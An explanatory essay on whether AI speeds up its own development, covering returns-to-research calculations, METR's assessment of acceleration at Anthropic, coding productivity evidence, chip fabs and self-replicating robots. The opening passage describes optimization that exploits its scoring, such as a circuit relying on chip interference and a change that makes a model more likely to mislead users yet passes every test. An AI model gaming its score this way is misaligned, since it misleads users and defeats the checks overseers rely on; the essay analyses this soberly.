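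Neither point guarantees that a better score means progress toward the goal. A commenter in the same Hacker News thread recalls an experiment in which a search algorithm designed a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The winning design relied on electrical interference within that particular chip, and the researchers could not reproduce it on another chip of the same model. An engineer would have ruled out such a design without thinking about it, but nothing in the scoring excluded it.

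Karpathy's result held up when he checked it with a bigger model and a different measure. AIDE² used four outside benchmarks for a similar check. Such checks matter because many gains in its kernel test looked real in isolation but shrank inside a working program. Nanochat's rules also let Karpathy reject a change that makes the code bloated or obscure, even if it shortens training time. The score doesn't measure those qualities, and rejecting such changes limits how far a search can go by piling up strange additions.

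Each step in a loop like Karpathy's is small, but thousands of trials scored by one number strongly optimize that number. The protection against harm comes from the checks around the loop and the model's limited capabilities. If a GPT-2-sized model trains faster for a bad reason, it wastes a few hours of someone's time. If developers ran the same loop on a model that millions of people use, a change that improved its predictions but made it slightly more likely to mislead users could pass every test Karpathy ran.

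## Whether AI's engineering speeds up its own progress, 2025–2026

An AI agent that makes training cheaper helps its developers build the next model, which may be a better engineer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, which speeds up the work. If this trend continues far enough, it would lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic considers this possible but not inevitable.

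### When the loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed number of chips. Each time it makes itself twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling may need more research than the last. How much more depends on the returns to research, defined as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If the returns are 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. The AI works twice as fast, so it finishes in 71% of the time. If the returns are 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. With returns of r, each doubling takes

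2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| Returns to research | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months | 31 years |

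The loop accelerates if the returns exceed 1 and fades if they are below 1. With returns of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so something the formula leaves out must eventually slow them down.

The threshold of 1 holds only if AI never has to wait for people, its copies do not duplicate one another's work, and doubling efficiency doubles the research. The last condition fails if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. The returns must also stay constant, but the estimates come from years when companies were rapidly adding staff and chips.

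Returns above 1 are not enough to sustain the loop if progress does little to speed up research. Chips had returns of about 5, based on figures from Bloom and his co-authors, but denser chips did not make the engineers who designed them proportionally faster. With returns of 5, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of density raises research effort by at least 15%.

### How strong is the loop now?

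Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three factors. The first is the returns to research, which they put at about 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much better algorithms increase a model's capability. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

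The last link is how much research a more capable model adds. They found almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculated how large the effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, or nearer 17% with exact compounding.

For comparison, they used Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more than the Anthropic model released in February 2025 alongside the company's first coding agent. Anthropic staff using another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, a little over half the rate the feedback loop needs to reach the threshold. At the required rate, 16 points would make research nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and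 research also depends on things other than labour.

They still expect the last link to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If that result carries over to real projects, AI is improving at the kind of judgment that the agents in Kirgis's experiment lacked.

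Progress could also accelerate temporarily, until the stages of training that AI has not improved make up nearly all of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect the fastest gains where AI can easily check its results.

AI might also improve rapidly at optimizing algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere, because the self-improvement loop requires only the skills that improve AI. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly disputes that automating AI research must soon lead to general superintelligence.

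### Efficiency and capability

Many models of AI speeding up its own progress treat units of research as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

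If AI can do 90% of the tasks and every project needs all of them in fixed proportions, research speeds up at most tenfold, however efficient AI becomes. The same limit applies to a program when 90% of its work can be divided among cores. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI both to learn more tasks and to become more efficient, and the slower of the two limits how fast research accelerates.

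Tadepalli estimates progress in capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes with 50% success. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. His central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. For the capability estimate, he assumes that plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, the estimate would fall to about 1.35 with his other numbers unchanged.

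The efficiency figure is barely above the threshold. In the simple loop, returns of 1.07 would make each doubling only about 4% quicker than the one before. The figure also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli divides progress in efficiency by the growth in research staff. Dividing instead by the growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which Cunningham and colleagues give as about 3.3-fold a year, would put the returns at about 0.77.

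When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ more than tenfold, and his model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he regards as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### More code and more software

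AI companies publish several measures of how much their models help. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that the company divided this work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far Claude had automated each. It used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals.

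The same report found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is compatible with the rise to 26% in the share of work that Claude leads. Even if that work took no human time and the staff moved on to the rest, they would get through only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the real saving is smaller.

The writer Ramez Naam went further that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reading the laboratories' own data as showing no such explosion. He noted that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. These are only one set of tasks, but succeeding at them is closer to what AI must do to speed up its own progress than producing more lines of code.

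Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase. A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix problems. If writing code was originally about 36% of that work, making it 2.8 times faster would raise the number of releases by 30%, and even instant coding would raise it by only 56%. Many small gains in coding can therefore add little to the output of finished software. Some of the additional code may also be less valuable.

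Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one, which may not be true, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Asking people how much AI helps them is no more reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI increased the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, but their speed by a factor of 3. A controlled trial is normally better evidence, but METR (2026) concluded in February that its trial had become unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too low.

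Researchers also disagree about how much more productive individuals must become to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take a roughly 40-fold improvement, about ten times what its staff had reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around fivefold. A modest disagreement about labour's share of research time can produce this eightfold gap. In the simplest formula for a bottleneck, a 40-fold speed-up in labour doubles progress if labour accounts for 51% of the time research takes, while a fivefold speed-up does so if labour accounts for 63%.

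### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times.

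METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it was very unsure of that number. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

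The headline estimate is less certain than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tests favour tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgment.

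Unreleased models explain part of the difference from Anthropic's earlier statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic promises extra security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already reached this threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's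 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The pace of progress can double even if the loop cannot sustain itself. Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, so that each unit of progress from new chips and staff produces another half unit through better AI, then a quarter, and so on. These add up to two units, so progress eventually settles at twice its former pace. If the company stopped adding chips and staff, progress would slow again. METR's result therefore fits the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues reasonably well, though it would also fit the early part of a real explosion.

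In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

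### Factories and chip production

AI companies can also use their revenue to buy more chips, which strengthens the loop but makes it depend on factories. An AI can test a change to a training program in five minutes, but an advanced chip typically spends around three months in the factory. If engineers need one month to plan a change and three to see the finished chips, an AI that plans instantly shortens the cycle from four months to three, which makes a series of such changes only a third faster.

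Trials use wafers and machine time that the fab could otherwise use to make products, although engineers can run trials in parallel and test a few processing steps without making a complete chip. Detecting a one-point improvement in yield can take about 3,200 wafers in a noisy plant. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month and sets aside 5% of them for experiments has 2,500 a month, too few for one such trial. An AI with a thousand good ideas would therefore help mainly by choosing the best one or finding a less noisy way to measure its effect.

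More fabs would allow more trials, but they take years to build and need lithography machines, which have long supply chains. Simulation can replace some experiments once engineers have checked it against real chips. A better design for a robot or solar panel also has to survive heat, vibration and wear. Engineers can speed up these tests, but if they speed them up too much, the tests no longer represent normal use.

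### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought considers what would happen if AI automated physical work too, and describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which it argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and their factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Finally, machines built at a very small scale might copy themselves within days or weeks. Forethought bases this last estimate on experience curves and comparisons with living things.

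A simplified calculation shows how an experience curve could lead from a year to a week. Suppose that robots build more robots, their number doubles in the first year, and each doubling reduces the work needed per robot by a fixed percentage. The next doubling then takes that much less time:

| Learning rate | Time until a doubling takes one week | Increase in the number of robots |
|---|---|---|
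| 20% | 4.9 years | 200,000-fold |
| 14% | 7.0 years | 80-million-fold |
| 5% | 20 years | 10^23-fold |

The 14% figure is the wartime estimate for labour hours, after allowing for progress that did not depend on output. The result is very sensitive to the learning rate, but all three rates imply enormous numbers of robots. Even the 20% curve leads from a million robots to about 200 billion. At 50 kilograms each, they would weigh 10 billion tonnes, about five times the world's annual steel production.

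The calculation also assumes that the whole production time shrinks along with the labour. If each robot needs a chip that takes three months to make, the number of robots can double every week only if the factories have already started enough chips for several doublings. Mines, power plants and buildings cause similar delays. Minerals have historically had learning rates near zero, so their share of the cost would grow as robots became cheaper, just as the price of coal came to limit how far the price of coal power could fall.

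Past data offer little guidance about such rapid growth, because most of them cannot separate the effect of production from the effect of research that would have continued anyway. AI could speed up that research too, but the learning rate would then reflect a past mix of production and research that no longer applied. The wartime records come closer to separating the two effects, but they cover only a few years of work done by people.

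Extending the curve to microscopic machines requires a further assumption, because making factory robots steadily cheaper does not turn them into molecular machines. Much of the fall in rocket costs also came from moving to new designs. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, so rapid copying is physically possible. But they copy only themselves, from a ready supply of nutrients, while a robot factory would also have to reproduce its chips, motors and power supply.
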